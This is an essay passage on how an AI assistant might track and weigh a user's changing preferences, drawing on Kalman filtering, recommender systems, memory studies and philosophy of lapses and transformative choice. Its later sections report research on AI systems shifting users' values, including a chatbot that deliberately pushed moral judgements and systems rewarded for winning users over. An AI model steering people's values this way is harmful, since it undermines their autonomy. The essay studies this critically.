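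Preferences may also settle with practice. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people decided which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. When the same pair came up again, they changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. For 55 people, the answers to repeated pairs were relatively unstable but the model was relatively stable, which looks more like noise than drift. People whose answers were more stable tended to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on.

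Keswani and colleagues see two possible reasons for this narrowing. The participants may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better evidence, or they may have become tired, which would make the earlier answers more reliable. An assistant can't tell which happened from the choices alone, so it would also need to know people's reasons.

### No neat order

Interests don't consistently outlast tastes in the data. Vocational interests, which are mostly tastes, were more stable in people's late twenties than life goals were over two years in one of the studies. Rankings of pictures were unstable, while smoking, which many people would rather give up, was among the most reliable things that Bagaïni and colleagues analysed. Momentary wants pass quickly, but some return at regular times.

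These comparisons are rough because the studies surveyed people of different ages and used questions that weren't equally reliable. A fair test would follow the same people's goals, tastes and everyday requests with equally reliable measures. Even that would miss some durable interests. Ruth's stake in her health doesn't shrink when she rates health as less important, so no survey of her priorities could show how long that stake lasts.

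Age and life events seem to predict stability at least as well as the kind of want does. Vocational interests settled between adolescence and the late twenties, and people's ideals were less stable if they had become parents or planned to. This favours the single learner that Lu and colleagues describe, which could give each want its own chance of changing. The learner would need estimates of both how much a want tends to change and how much a person's answers vary by chance to decide how far to adjust after a new answer. Those estimates could justify adjusting less for a 45-year-old's liking for practical work than for a 19-year-old's career plan, even though the plan is a durable interest and the liking is a taste.

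## Setting how fast each layer is revised

If Ruth's assistant can estimate how much a want tends to change and how much her answers vary by chance, it can calculate how much each new answer should change its estimate of what she wants. The calculation comes from economics. In 1956, Milton Friedman assumed that people forecast their income by averaging past income, with weights that shrink by the same factor for every step back in time. He argued only informally that this was sensible, but in 1960 John Muth worked out the conditions under which it is the best forecast. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* derives his result with the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from observations that contain error.

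### The best speed for a drifting preference

Suppose a number *x* represents how long Ruth likes her answers to be. Between observations, *x* shifts by a random amount *w* with variance *q*. The assistant never sees *x* itself, only an observation *y* that also contains random noise *v* with variance *r*. So *q* measures drift and *r* measures noise:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=x_t+v_t$$

Let *P* be the variance of the assistant's error just before an observation, which measures how unsure it should be. The assistant then moves its estimate a fraction *K* of the way towards what it observes:

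$$\hat x_{\text{new}}=\hat x_{\text{old}}+K\,(y-\hat x_{\text{old}}),\qquad K=\frac{P}{P+r}$$

It moves further when it is unsure, and less far when the evidence is noisy. As *The Kalman Filter* sets out, each observation shrinks the error variance to (1 − *K*)*P*, and drift then adds *q*. After enough observations the two effects cancel, so that *P* = (1 − *K*)*P* + *q*. Substituting for *K* gives *P*² − *qP* − *qr* = 0, and the positive solution is

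$$P=\frac{q+\sqrt{q^2+4qr}}{2}$$

In QuantEcon's example, *q* is 1 and *r* is 25, which gives a *P* of about 5.52 and a *K* of about 0.18.

Each new observation multiplies the weight of older evidence by 1 − *K*. The weight therefore halves after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − *K*) observations. The table shows three cases with *r* = 1.

| Drift between observations (*q*) | Update speed (*K*) | Observations until old evidence loses half its weight | Observations to make up 90% of a sudden change |
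|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 69 | 230 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 7 | 23 |
| 10 | 0.92 | Less than 1 | 1 |

In the last case, a single new observation cuts the weight of the old evidence by 92%. A *q* of 0.0001 might suit a lasting commitment, 0.01 a taste, and 10 what someone wants from hour to hour. Because *q* is the drift between observations, it depends on how often the assistant makes them. If it asks Ruth about her Italian every four weeks instead of every week, four times as much drift builds up between answers, and the best *K* in the first row roughly doubles.

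Only the ratio of *q* to *r* affects *K*. A low *K* can therefore mean that the want is stable or that the evidence is poor, so an assistant shouldn't revise a want at the same speed for all evidence. Suppose its uncertainty about Ruth's interest in Italian, *P*, has settled at 0.105, as in the middle row. A routine request with a noise variance of 1 should move the estimate about 10% of the way towards what the request suggests. If Ruth says she has given up Italian and explains why, that considered statement, with a noise variance of 0.01, should move the estimate 91% of the way, without the assistant needing 69 more conversations to believe her.

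The assistant should also learn faster from a new user. If *P* starts at 1 and *q* is only 0.0001, *K* is 0.5 for the first observation, 0.33 for the second and about 0.09 for the tenth, and it falls to 0.01 only much later. An assistant that started with *K* at 0.01 because interests are supposed to be stable would stay close to its initial guess for months.

### Updating fast and forgetting fast

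In Muth's model, every shift in a preference lasts until another shift replaces it, so the best forecast for tomorrow is also the best forecast for next year. An assistant therefore can't handle momentary requests just by using a very high *K*.

Suppose the assistant expects Ruth to want three lines and she asks for twenty. With a *K* of 0.92, its estimate jumps to about 19 lines. That suits the rest of tonight's conversation, but the assistant would also give her about 19 lines when she asks for a train time tomorrow. It makes a similar mistake in OpenAI's example, where a user in California still gets Singapore takeaway suggestions.

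The model needs a second number to say how much of a departure survives to the next occasion. Let *m* be Ruth's usual taste and *φ* the share of any departure from it that remains after one occasion. Her expected want after *n* occasions is then

$$E[x_n]=m+\phi^{\,n}(x_0-m)$$

With a *φ* of 0.1, the assistant would expect Ruth to want between four and five lines next time. A momentary request and a standing instruction such as "from now on, be more detailed" both have a high *K*, but *φ* is low for the request and near 1 for the instruction. Both have the same effect tonight, so an assistant that learned only how fast to revise couldn't tell them apart.

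### Sudden changes

In Muth's model, preferences change through many small shifts, but life events can change a preference all at once. Suppose Ruth, who liked short answers for reading on the train, now works from home and wants full explanations. The assistant needs 23 observations to move its estimate 90% of the way to her new preference if *K* is 0.095, and 230 if *K* is 0.01.

Permanently raising *K* would cause errors the rest of the time. If drift is 0.0001, raising *K* from 0.01 to 0.5 makes the error variance more than 30 times as large, because the estimate follows every chance variation.

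Change detection avoids this by speeding up revision only when recent evidence differs too much from the estimate. In the Kalman filter, this means increasing *P*. If *P* jumps from 0.1 to 10, *K* for the next observation rises from about 0.1 to 0.91, then falls again as evidence accumulates.

Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, apply a similar idea to chatbots. Their method tracks tone, length, emotion, information density and formality. For each, it keeps a plain average over the last few turns and an exponential average that changes more slowly, then blends the two to write an instruction such as "Length: brief". It also measures the gap between the averages, relative to how variable they are, and treats a large gap as a sign of change.

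The table shows the fast and slow averages for a user whose preferred length has long been 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and who then starts asking for 0.8. The fast average covers five turns, and the slow one keeps 95% of its old value each turn.

| Long answers requested in a row | Fast average | Slow average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
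| 5 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

A detector with a threshold of 0.25 would ignore one long request and respond to the third in a row. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but delay the response to real changes.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on questions about long conversations. On questions involving time, a memory system called A-MEM had a combined score of 22.35 with the method added. The score fell to 15.36 without the fast average, 14.05 without the slow one and 16.24 without change detection. These drops are weaker evidence for two speeds than they appear, because a version that never updated its preferences after the first five turns scored 19.47, higher than either average alone. That version also beat either average alone in the other three memory systems. The scores also measure how closely an answer's words match a reference answer, which is weak evidence of whether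 the user liked its style.

A more basic problem is that the method measures preferred length from the assistant's own replies, so an assistant that writes long replies could conclude that its user likes them. Detecting a change in behaviour also doesn't show whether the assistant should follow the new behaviour. In Sun and colleagues' example, a user who has enjoyed short jokes says, "Actually, I have a serious task now," and asks for more detail. The detector correctly identifies the change and rewrites the preferences. But the user may want jokes again once the task is done, and the example ends too soon to show whether the assistant would return to them.

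### Two speeds at Pinterest

Pinterest, a site where people save images and links to themed boards, has used two speeds on a much larger scale. In *PinnerFormer*, Pancha, Leskovec and colleagues (2022) describe the slow part, a numerical summary of each user that the company recomputes daily. They trained it to predict long-term engagement instead of just the next action. In *TransAct*, Xia, Badani and colleagues (2023) added a fast part that reads the user's last 100 actions in real time.

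In offline tests, removing the fast part reduced the number of items users saved from the top three recommendations by 8.6%, while removing the slow part reduced it by 2.5%. In a live test, adding the fast part raised saves by 11% and cut the number of items people hid by 10%. Saves rose by 17% among people who hadn't saved anything in the previous 28 days, probably because the slow part had little data about them.

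Responding so quickly also narrowed the range of broad topics in the feed by 2% to 3%, because the system kept recommending whatever the user had just looked at. Xia and colleagues reduced the drop to 1% by hiding a random stretch of recent actions, up to 24 hours long, during training. An assistant could make the same mistake by filling its answers to Ruth with tenancy law for a week after she asks about one flat.

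Pinterest later combined the two histories in *TransAct V2* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025), where one network reads both recent actions and a history that can cover years. For each item it might recommend, the system finds the most similar past actions and always adds the latest ones. Saves rose by 6.35% compared with the 2023 version, and the range of topics grew slightly. The new version also had a new training objective, but this alone had no significant effect on saves.

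Muth's average gives old evidence less weight whatever it is about, but in the newer Pinterest system, a two-year-old action can still count if it resembles the item under consideration. That should work better for wants that come and go. If Ruth asks about Italian table manners only before her yearly visit to her cousins, last year's questions are more useful than last week's as the next visit approaches, but an assistant that discounted everything by age would give them almost no weight.

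Recommender engineers haven't settled on one arrangement. *UniPinRec* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses one shared encoder of the user's actions both to find candidate items and to rank them on Pinterest. *Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization* (2026) keeps a compact long-term summary, partly because processing very long histories takes so much computing power. Because a separate slow model can be a way to save computing power, its existence doesn't show that people have a separate kind of want.

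These systems also learn from saves, clicks and hides, which mostly reveal tastes, so the results can't show how fast to revise an estimate of what someone has a stake in.

### When the old value wins

Most chat assistants don't calculate *K*. A language model reads notes or past messages, and how much weight it gives each piece of evidence comes from its training. Even with the latest information in its context, the model can still use an older version.

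In *When Context Changes* (2026), Guo, Fang and colleagues changed the value of a variable several times and asked for the current one. In one test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, made 333 errors, 331 of which were old values of the same variable. Equally long texts without changes caused almost no errors. In a test with conversations about preferences, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the model's internal activity. Even when the model answered with an old value, the classifier gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%, so the model still held information about the new value.

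Guo and colleagues trace the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier text. In their simplified account, each value *j* gets an attention score *s*ⱼ, and the model copies a value with a probability that depends on its score. If the current value has score *s*_c and there are *k* old ones, it wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c}+\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{s_j}}$$

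If the current value gets twice as much attention as each old one, the model picks it 67% of the time against one old value but only 29% against five. A user who has changed her mind five times is therefore harder for the model than one who has changed it once, even if her latest statement is just as clear. In Muth's average, by contrast, all the older evidence together gets a weight of 1 − *K*, however many old observations there are.

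Stronger models handle simple cases well. GPT-5 and Gemini found the current value in all 36 tests in which a variable had 256 old values. But frontier models failed when they had to work out the current state from a long series of connected changes. With logs of 2,048 warehouse and software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's responses hit the length limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when given a summary of the current state instead of the logs. Conversations about preferences are rarely as complicated as these logs, and the study doesn't estimate how often such errors happen in real use.

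Mentioning an old preference can also lead a model to use it again. Moving a sentence about an old value closer to the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of old-value errors from 14.8% to 36.7%, even though the sentence said the value was no longer current. GPT-4o made no such errors in either position. Adding the current value just before the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 37.6% to 88.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 41.7% to 65.4%. For an assistant with a weaker model, it makes sense to keep one up-to-date note of Ruth's preferred length and leave out earlier versions unless she asks about them.

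Deleting the old versions would lose the reason for the change. *TransMem* stores the old preference, the new one, the kind of change, the reason for it and the date the new preference takes effect. In its example, a user who liked quick solo workouts joins a hiking group and comes to prefer longer, sociable exercise outdoors. If the group later breaks up, an assistant with this record would have reason to ask whether the preference still holds.

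TransMem also waits before recording a change. When a message fits a known topic but mentions new people, activities or constraints, the system puts it in a buffer. Once the buffer is full, a language model compares the buffered messages with older facts to look for a change. This keeps the system from overreacting to isolated remarks, but explicit corrections such as "From now on, be more detailed" should take effect at once.

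On PersonaMem, an earlier benchmark of changing preferences, TransMem with the larger of two Qwen models answered 69.3% of questions correctly in the shorter histories, against 64.4% for the next best system. In the longer histories, the scores were 64.7% and 61.6%, and TransMem's clearest advantage was in applying preferences to new situations (73.7% against 68.4%). It was slightly worse than the best competitor at identifying the latest preference (69.2% against 70.5%), so the records seem to help more with applying a changed preference than with identifying it. For questions about how and why preferences had changed, the larger model did best when it simply read the full history.

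### Acting on a preference that may have changed

An assistant also has to decide what to do while its estimate of a preference is uncertain. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, classifies a preference as established if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence is ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence has replaced it. For example, a user's preference for savoury food is established when she states it, becomes uncertain when she later mentions exploring local bakeries, and is revised when she says that she has come to enjoy something sweet.

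In the study, three annotators read each of 500 conversations in five languages and said which reply they preferred. Some replies acted directly on the old preference. Others asked an open question, checked whether the preference still held, offered several options or acknowledged a change. Eight language models also had to write their own replies and pick suitable ones from a list.

| State of the preference | People chose acting on the old preference | Models mainly acted on it | Models picked a suitable reply | Models wrote a suitable reply |
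|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 83% | 90.3% | 83.1% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 59% | 82.4% | 36.9% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 52% | 83.5% | 47.9% |

People agreed strongly about established preferences, and asking about them again would be a nuisance. When the preference was uncertain, their choices split almost evenly among checking it (28.4%), asking an open question (27.0%) and offering options (26.6%). The models adjusted in the right direction, but not nearly enough.

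The comparison isn't exact, since people chose from prepared replies and the models wrote their own. Dey and colleagues also classified each reply by its main strategy, so a reply that recommended a savoury restaurant and then asked whether the user would prefer a bakery could count as acting on the old preference. When any suitable element in a reply was enough, the models' scores rose but stayed low, at 49.1% for uncertain preferences and 57.4% for revised ones. The fifteen annotators judged simulated conversations, so their choices don't show how much checking people would tolerate from their own assistant.

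The gap between picking and writing suitable replies suggests that the models could recognize good behaviour but didn't choose it unprompted. When told which strategy to use, they followed it 95% of the time. Giving them a correct summary of which preferences were established, uncertain or revised had almost no effect. Worked examples raised the share of suitable replies for revised preferences by 4.7 percentage points but lowered it for established ones by 3.4, so the examples mostly made the models more cautious.

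Training worked better. From the internal activity of four open models, Dey and colleagues could read both the state of the preference and the strategy the model was about to use, but they found little connection between the two. They then rewarded each model for matching its internal choice of strategy to people's choices for each state. On average, 65.5% of replies were suitable after this training, compared with 55.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 48.0% before any training.

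### Could one learner set every speed?

The single learner could be a hierarchical model, which gives each want its own drift and each kind of evidence its own noise, and estimates both from data. In Muth's model, successive observations contain the necessary information:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_t-y_{t-1})=q+2r$$

$$\operatorname{Cov}(y_t-y_{t-1},\,y_{t-1}-y_{t-2})=-r$$

The second line is negative because noise tends to reverse itself. If Ruth's answer is too high by chance in January, it will probably fall in March, whereas real drift doesn't tend to reverse. A variance of 2.01 and a covariance of −1 would mean that *r* is 1 and *q* is 0.01.

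If *q* were only 0.0001, the variance would be 2.0001. The learner could hardly distinguish that from 2.01 using one person's answers, so it would also need data from other people with similar wants. A designer could define "similar" by layer, pooling all interests together and all tastes together. But stability also varies with age, life events and topic. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) found that Pinterest users tended to return to saved items on health and home decor after three to six days, but sooner to items on finance and electronics. Those intervals are only days long, and returning to an item isn't the same as keeping a preference, but the finding suggests that one speed for all tastes would be crude. The case for a single learner is stronger on update speed, because three fixed speeds would at best approximate what it could learn.

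Evidence is harder. The Kalman filter assumes that errors average out, but Ruth's requests for finished translations may always err in the same direction, because she only asks when she is in a hurry. If *b* is that constant bias, the assistant observes

$$y_t=x_t+b+v_t$$

Suppose Ruth's interest in Italian is 9 out of 10, but her requests suggest 2. Then the bias, *b*, is −7. The requests fit equally well with an interest of 2 and no bias, and a thousand more would only make the assistant surer that interest and bias add up to 2. Someone has to decide that her considered statements are the better measure of her interest, and the record of her requests can't justify that decision. A single learner could assume this, but it would need a different assumption for her taste in answer length.

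The Meta results suggest that good estimates don't determine how much an assistant should defer either. Giving the models correct information about the state of each preference barely changed their behaviour, but they improved when they were also trained on what people wanted an assistant to do in that state. One model learned this for all the preferences in the study, so the result doesn't favour three separate learners. But the preferences concerned things like hotels, food and styles of reply, and the study didn't test whether people want an assistant to treat a taste and an interest differently when it is equally sure of both. An assistant might estimate that short answers and learning Italian each matter to Ruth at 9 out of 10, with the same *P*. She could still want it to shorten its answers without comment, but to mention her Italian when she asks for another finished translation.

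## Telling a changed interest from a lapse or an outside influence

Suppose Ruth goes six weeks without doing any Italian exercises or asking about grammar, but still wants a finished translation of every letter. She may have given up Italian, she may be busy or discouraged, or she may have stopped bothering to practise after months of getting translations without effort.

Ruth's silence leaves it unclear whether she has lost interest. If a learner who still cares has a one in three chance of taking such a break, and one who has given up is certain to, an assistant that was 80% confident of her interest should now be 57% confident. Even if it knew that she cared less, it would have to decide whether to keep helping her with her resolution or go along with her not practising.

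### Anchors and horizons

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) calls this choice the anchoring problem. He imagines an adviser that models both who its user is and who she wants to become, and gives the advice most likely to bring the two closer together. But who she wants to become can also change. The adviser can "drop anchor" by keeping to the values she started with, which may hold her to a self-image she has outgrown, or "chase the horizon" by adopting each new self-image, which may lead it to treat an excuse as a goal.

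Tastes rarely raise this problem. If Ruth starts to enjoy long answers, the assistant can write them and easily change back later. She has more to lose from a wrong guess about an interest, and people are most tempted to disown a goal when it becomes hard.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) found in simulations that stronger anchoring to past preferences consistently left the population worse off, though faster updating might offset some of the harm. This is evidence against anchoring as a general policy, but an assistant can't use it to determine whether a particular user is making excuses.

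In Lang's main example, the adviser reminds a user who is a lapsed vegetarian of their ideals, and the user replies that they don't hold those values. The adviser may have misunderstood the user from the start, or the user may have changed. The user may also still hold the values but deny it, out of poor self-knowledge or to excuse a weakness. Saying they "never" held the values suggests the first explanation, and saying they "no longer" hold them suggests the second, but a user making excuses could say either.

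Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which the adviser and user work out together what has happened. The adviser explains why it doubts the user's account, and the user explains why they think their values have changed, without having to defend the new values. A sudden, large and poorly explained change calls for more explanation than a small one. The adviser can't veto a change, but it doesn't revise its models without support, and it waits if the evidence stays unclear. Lang suggests that users who feel they have betrayed themselves may have lapsed, while feeling estranged from the old goal points to a real change, though neither feeling is conclusive.

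### Reasons a learner doesn't have yet

Lang takes his account of lapses from Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018). Some conflicts are only about time or money, such as having one day in a town and wanting both a hike and a concert. In others, a person is torn between two outlooks and can't take both at once. For example, a committed vegetarian thinks the taste of meat is no reason at all to eat it, but part of them is still drawn to it. Callard thinks a weak-willed person endorses one outlook and acts on the other.

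An aspirant, in Callard's sense, is trying to acquire a value that she can't yet fully appreciate. Someone who studies music in order to love it acts partly for reasons she will see clearly only once she loves it. Ruth may be in this position if she can't yet say what would be good about joking with her cousins in Italian. Her vagueness wouldn't show that she never cared. Lang thinks co-reasoning suits aspirants because they need other people's help to grasp what they want. But they could struggle to meet his burden of proof, since people can't explain a new aspiration well.

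Callard's distinction is hard to use for detecting lapses because the outlook people endorse isn't always the better one. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. By his own principles he is lapsing, but most readers think his action shows better values than his principles do. Lang accepts such cases and therefore supports the endorsed outlook only by default. Ruth might have spent her six weeks painting and begun to discover that it matters more to her than Italian, before she could explain why.

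### Choosing for a later self

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about larger changes. An experience transforms someone epistemically if it teaches her something she could learn in no other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's example of tasting durian, a fruit whose flavour descriptions can't convey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, an experience transforms someone personally if it changes things like her core preferences and goals, as falling in love can.

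People often choose by imagining each outcome and picking the one they would value most. Paul argues that this fails for a transformative experience when the person can't know beforehand what it will be like for her and may value different things once she has had it. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, treat the possible change in values as a separate problem, asking whether a person should choose only by the preferences she has beforehand.

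One objection is that people don't have to rely on imagination. Ruth could ask adults who have learned their family's language how it turned out for them, then estimate the value of learning hers as she would anything else uncertain. She could also act on her commitment to her mother's family without picturing the result. This deals fairly well with the first problem but not the second, because the people she asks have already changed. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) argues that for transformative choices, asking whether people approve by their own standards may give no single answer, since they might be happy either way.

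Missing six weeks of exercises does not in itself change what Ruth cares about. But she may have had a baby or lost her mother in those weeks, which could change it, and the assistant might know only that it hasn't heard from her.

Richard Pettigrew proposes counting a person's different selves together. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, draws on a theory he developed in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). In simplified form, the value of an option *a* is a weighted sum of what it is worth to each past, present and future self *i*:

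$$V(a)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(a)$$

Suppose continuing with Italian is worth 10 to the Ruth of last January, 2 to Ruth today and 8 to the person she would become by continuing. Stopping is worth 0 to last January's Ruth, 5 to today's and 7 to the person she would become by stopping. If the past, present and future Ruths get weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, continuing scores higher, 5.4 to 4.6. If 0.1 of the weight moves from last January's Ruth to today's, stopping scores higher, 5.1 to 4.6.

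The main objection is that the outcome can depend on weights the formula doesn't supply. The formula also assumes that a score of 8 means the same for one self as for another. And a future self could approve of an option only because someone else shaped her values. Pettigrew discusses this problem for governments that "nudge" citizens, steering their choices without forbidding any. If the nudge changes people's values, their later approval can't show that it was legitimate.

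### When the assistant causes the change

Designers may judge an assistant by its users' approval, which the assistant itself can create. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using reward functions that score how much a person values each thing an AI might do. In their model, a person's reward function can change, including as a result of the AI's actions.

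In one example, Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and an AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once a nudge has made her energetic, she scores further nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Whenever the trainer leaves her alone, she is tired in the next round. The table shows the totals over three rounds.

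| Whose scores count | Nudge every time | Never nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Diana as she is in each round | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Diana as she was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Diana as she is at the end | 300 | 30 |

Many people would probably favour the nudge. But Carroll and colleagues give exactly the same numbers to a case in which a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want to see them at first, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone. Because the scores are the same in both cases, a single learner that estimated every preference perfectly would still need someone to decide which changes were acceptable.

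Developers often make that choice implicitly when they pick a training method. Recommender systems that maximize engagement over time resemble the first row, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Training on ratings of finished answers resembles the last row, because the rater judges after the answer has had its effect. The middle row avoids rewarding the AI for winning the user over, but it can lock in the user's first preferences. For example, if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when he first used the system, a system following the middle row would try to keep him one.

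Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. Looking less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either, since clickbait pays off at once and damages trust later. Their own most cautious proposal allows a policy *π* only if every version of the person, *θ*, would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing:

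$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta$$

*EU* is the total score that the person expects. In the examples above, this rules out the conspiracy theories and the workout, because the earlier Bob and the tired Diana both object. For Ruth, it might allow an occasional question about Italian that she wouldn't mind even after giving up, but not daily reminders.

An assistant can influence what someone wants without trying to persuade them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, especially if their first preference was weak or uncertain. Each finished translation could therefore make Ruth slightly more likely to want another. A later version of *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how far and how fast a system may move preferences from where they would otherwise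 have gone. Such a limit could stop sudden manipulation, but the size of a change doesn't show whether the influence was good, since an excellent Italian tutor might change Ruth more than a flatterer would.

### A thinking partner that shifted people's priorities

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) tested whether an assistant can shift people's priorities without trying to. In the experiment, 200 American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. After each dilemma, they completed a different 19-item section of a standard questionnaire about their own values.

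Nobody used AI for the first and third dilemmas. For the second, 150 people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to act as a thinking partner, without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 people used the same chat window to read a fixed text that AI models had written from considerations already in the dilemma. The researchers varied the order of the dilemmas and of the questionnaire sections so that neither order could explain the result.

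The main score was the weight people gave to personal concerns, such as achievement and independence, minus the weight they gave to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Compared with the group that only read, this score rose by 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) with ChatGPT, 0.38 (0.46) with Claude and 0.31 (0.37) with Gemini, on a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 6. People mostly gave more weight to success and status, while their concern for others hardly fell. After the third dilemma, the differences were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

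The conversation shifted people more than reading a fixed text of AI-written considerations did, but the reason is unclear because those who chatted also spent about four minutes longer on the task. Participants were advising strangers, so the effect could be larger or smaller for decisions about their own lives. Their opinions of the assistant didn't predict how far they shifted, so an assistant can't rule out influence by asking whether the user found it helpful.

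If Ruth and her assistant discuss her plans one evening and she concludes that her career matters more than her mother's family, the assistant should ask her again on another day before rewriting its notes.

A lasting change could still come from the assistant. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot pushed people's moral judgements in a chosen direction during short conversations, and the effects persisted for 14 days. The two experiments measured different things, but the effects may also have differed in duration because this chatbot pushed people deliberately.

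Turning off memory probably wouldn't remove such effects. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked a model for advice every day for five days. Some had a model that remembered earlier conversations or knew their answers to a survey, and others had one without personalization. Several changes came mainly from repeated use, although personalization did affect people's attitudes and behaviour in seeking advice and sharing information.

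### Users who don't want the discussion

Rahman and colleagues' result poses a problem for co-reasoning, because their thinking partner left every decision to the user and still changed people's priorities. Lang recognizes the general danger, which he calls the interference problem. An adviser might tell a user something false about herself that becomes true because she believes it. He suggests that advisers should by default make only factual claims, in neutral wording, but choosing which facts to mention can also influence people.

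Many users won't want to discuss their values. Lang leaves people with little self-insight, or little capacity for long discussion, to further work, and people who could discuss their values but would rather not are in a similar position. Lang's adviser doesn't revise its models without support, so under co-reasoning it will keep relying on a user's old values if she won't explain herself.

Some people prefer an assistant that decides for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of each occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more approval than average. Sharma and colleagues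 suggest this may show a weakness of short-term ratings or a real wish to defer.

Deferring to an assistant can be harmless. In Sharma and colleagues' framework, losing a skill matters only if people need it to judge and act by their own values. Ruth could let the assistant write to her landlord in Turin, but it can't joke with her cousins for her. Some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

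For people who don't want a debate, the assistant could ask whether to continue, pause or drop the goal, and require no reasons. If the user doesn't answer, it could keep the goal on record but stop acting on it. This approach makes excuses easier than Lang's method does, because the user can drop a goal with one word. Closer questioning seems reasonable for someone who asked the assistant in advance to hold her to a goal.

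### Signs of growth, lapse and influence

| | Growth | Lapse | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she says about the old goal | It no longer feels like hers, and she may be able to say why | She still wants it and is annoyed with herself | She repeats someone else's reasons and can't add to them |
| When the change began | After an event in her life, or gradually | In a busy or discouraging period | Soon after the assistant or someone close to her began acting differently |
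| What took the goal's place | Another pursuit, or a better way to the same end | Nothing much | Whatever became easier or won approval |
| What happens later | The change lasts | She returns when the pressure eases | It often fades when the influence stops |

These signs can mislead. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study reused words and ideas from their conversations with the models, but those who reused more didn't shift further. So repeating the assistant's phrases is only weak evidence of influence. The columns also overlap, since a good teacher influences people in ways that help them grow, and someone who lapses for long enough may really lose interest.

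In Ruth's case, the assistant should first check its own records. If it used to invite her to try the first paragraph and stopped just before the six weeks began, it may have caused the change. It could invite her again for the next few letters and see whether she accepts.

If the assistant finds nothing like that, it could ask her at a quiet moment, "You haven't practised Italian for six weeks. Do you want to continue, pause or drop it?" If she says she has been hopeless lately and a big project at work ends on Friday, that sounds like a lapse, so the assistant should keep the goal and leave her alone until the project is over. If she says her cousins prefer to speak English and she would rather spend the course money on visiting them, her goal has changed for a sensible reason. The assistant should then retire the goal but keep her interest in being close to her family.

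The hardest reply to interpret would be "There's no point, you do it better than I ever will." It could reflect a considered decision, discouragement or the influence of all the translations the assistant has done for her. The assistant could point out that she wanted to talk to her family, and that its translations of her letters don't let her do that. It could then pause the goal and ask once more in a few weeks. If she doesn't reply at all, it should pause the goal and send no more reminders before the review they had planned for next summer.

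## Deciding how far to defer to each layer

Suppose Ruth tells her assistant that she still wants to learn Italian, then asks the next evening for another finished translation. The assistant now has a good idea of her interest, her taste and her request, but it still has to decide how far to go along with each.

### Who decides what

Ruth could have the final say over what the assistant does now, what it remembers about her, or what is good for her. Having one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, most people think an adult may order a third dessert even if it will make him ill, so he has authority over the order even if he is wrong about what is good for him.

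Users currently make few of the decisions about what assistants remember. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 80 people. Only 84, or 4%, followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "note that". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share, 4.6%, among 7,051 memory updates. Dash and colleagues searched for particular words, so they may have missed requests like "from now on, keep it short", but probably too few to change the conclusion. They also found that ChatGPT had saved health information about 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive details unless the user asks.

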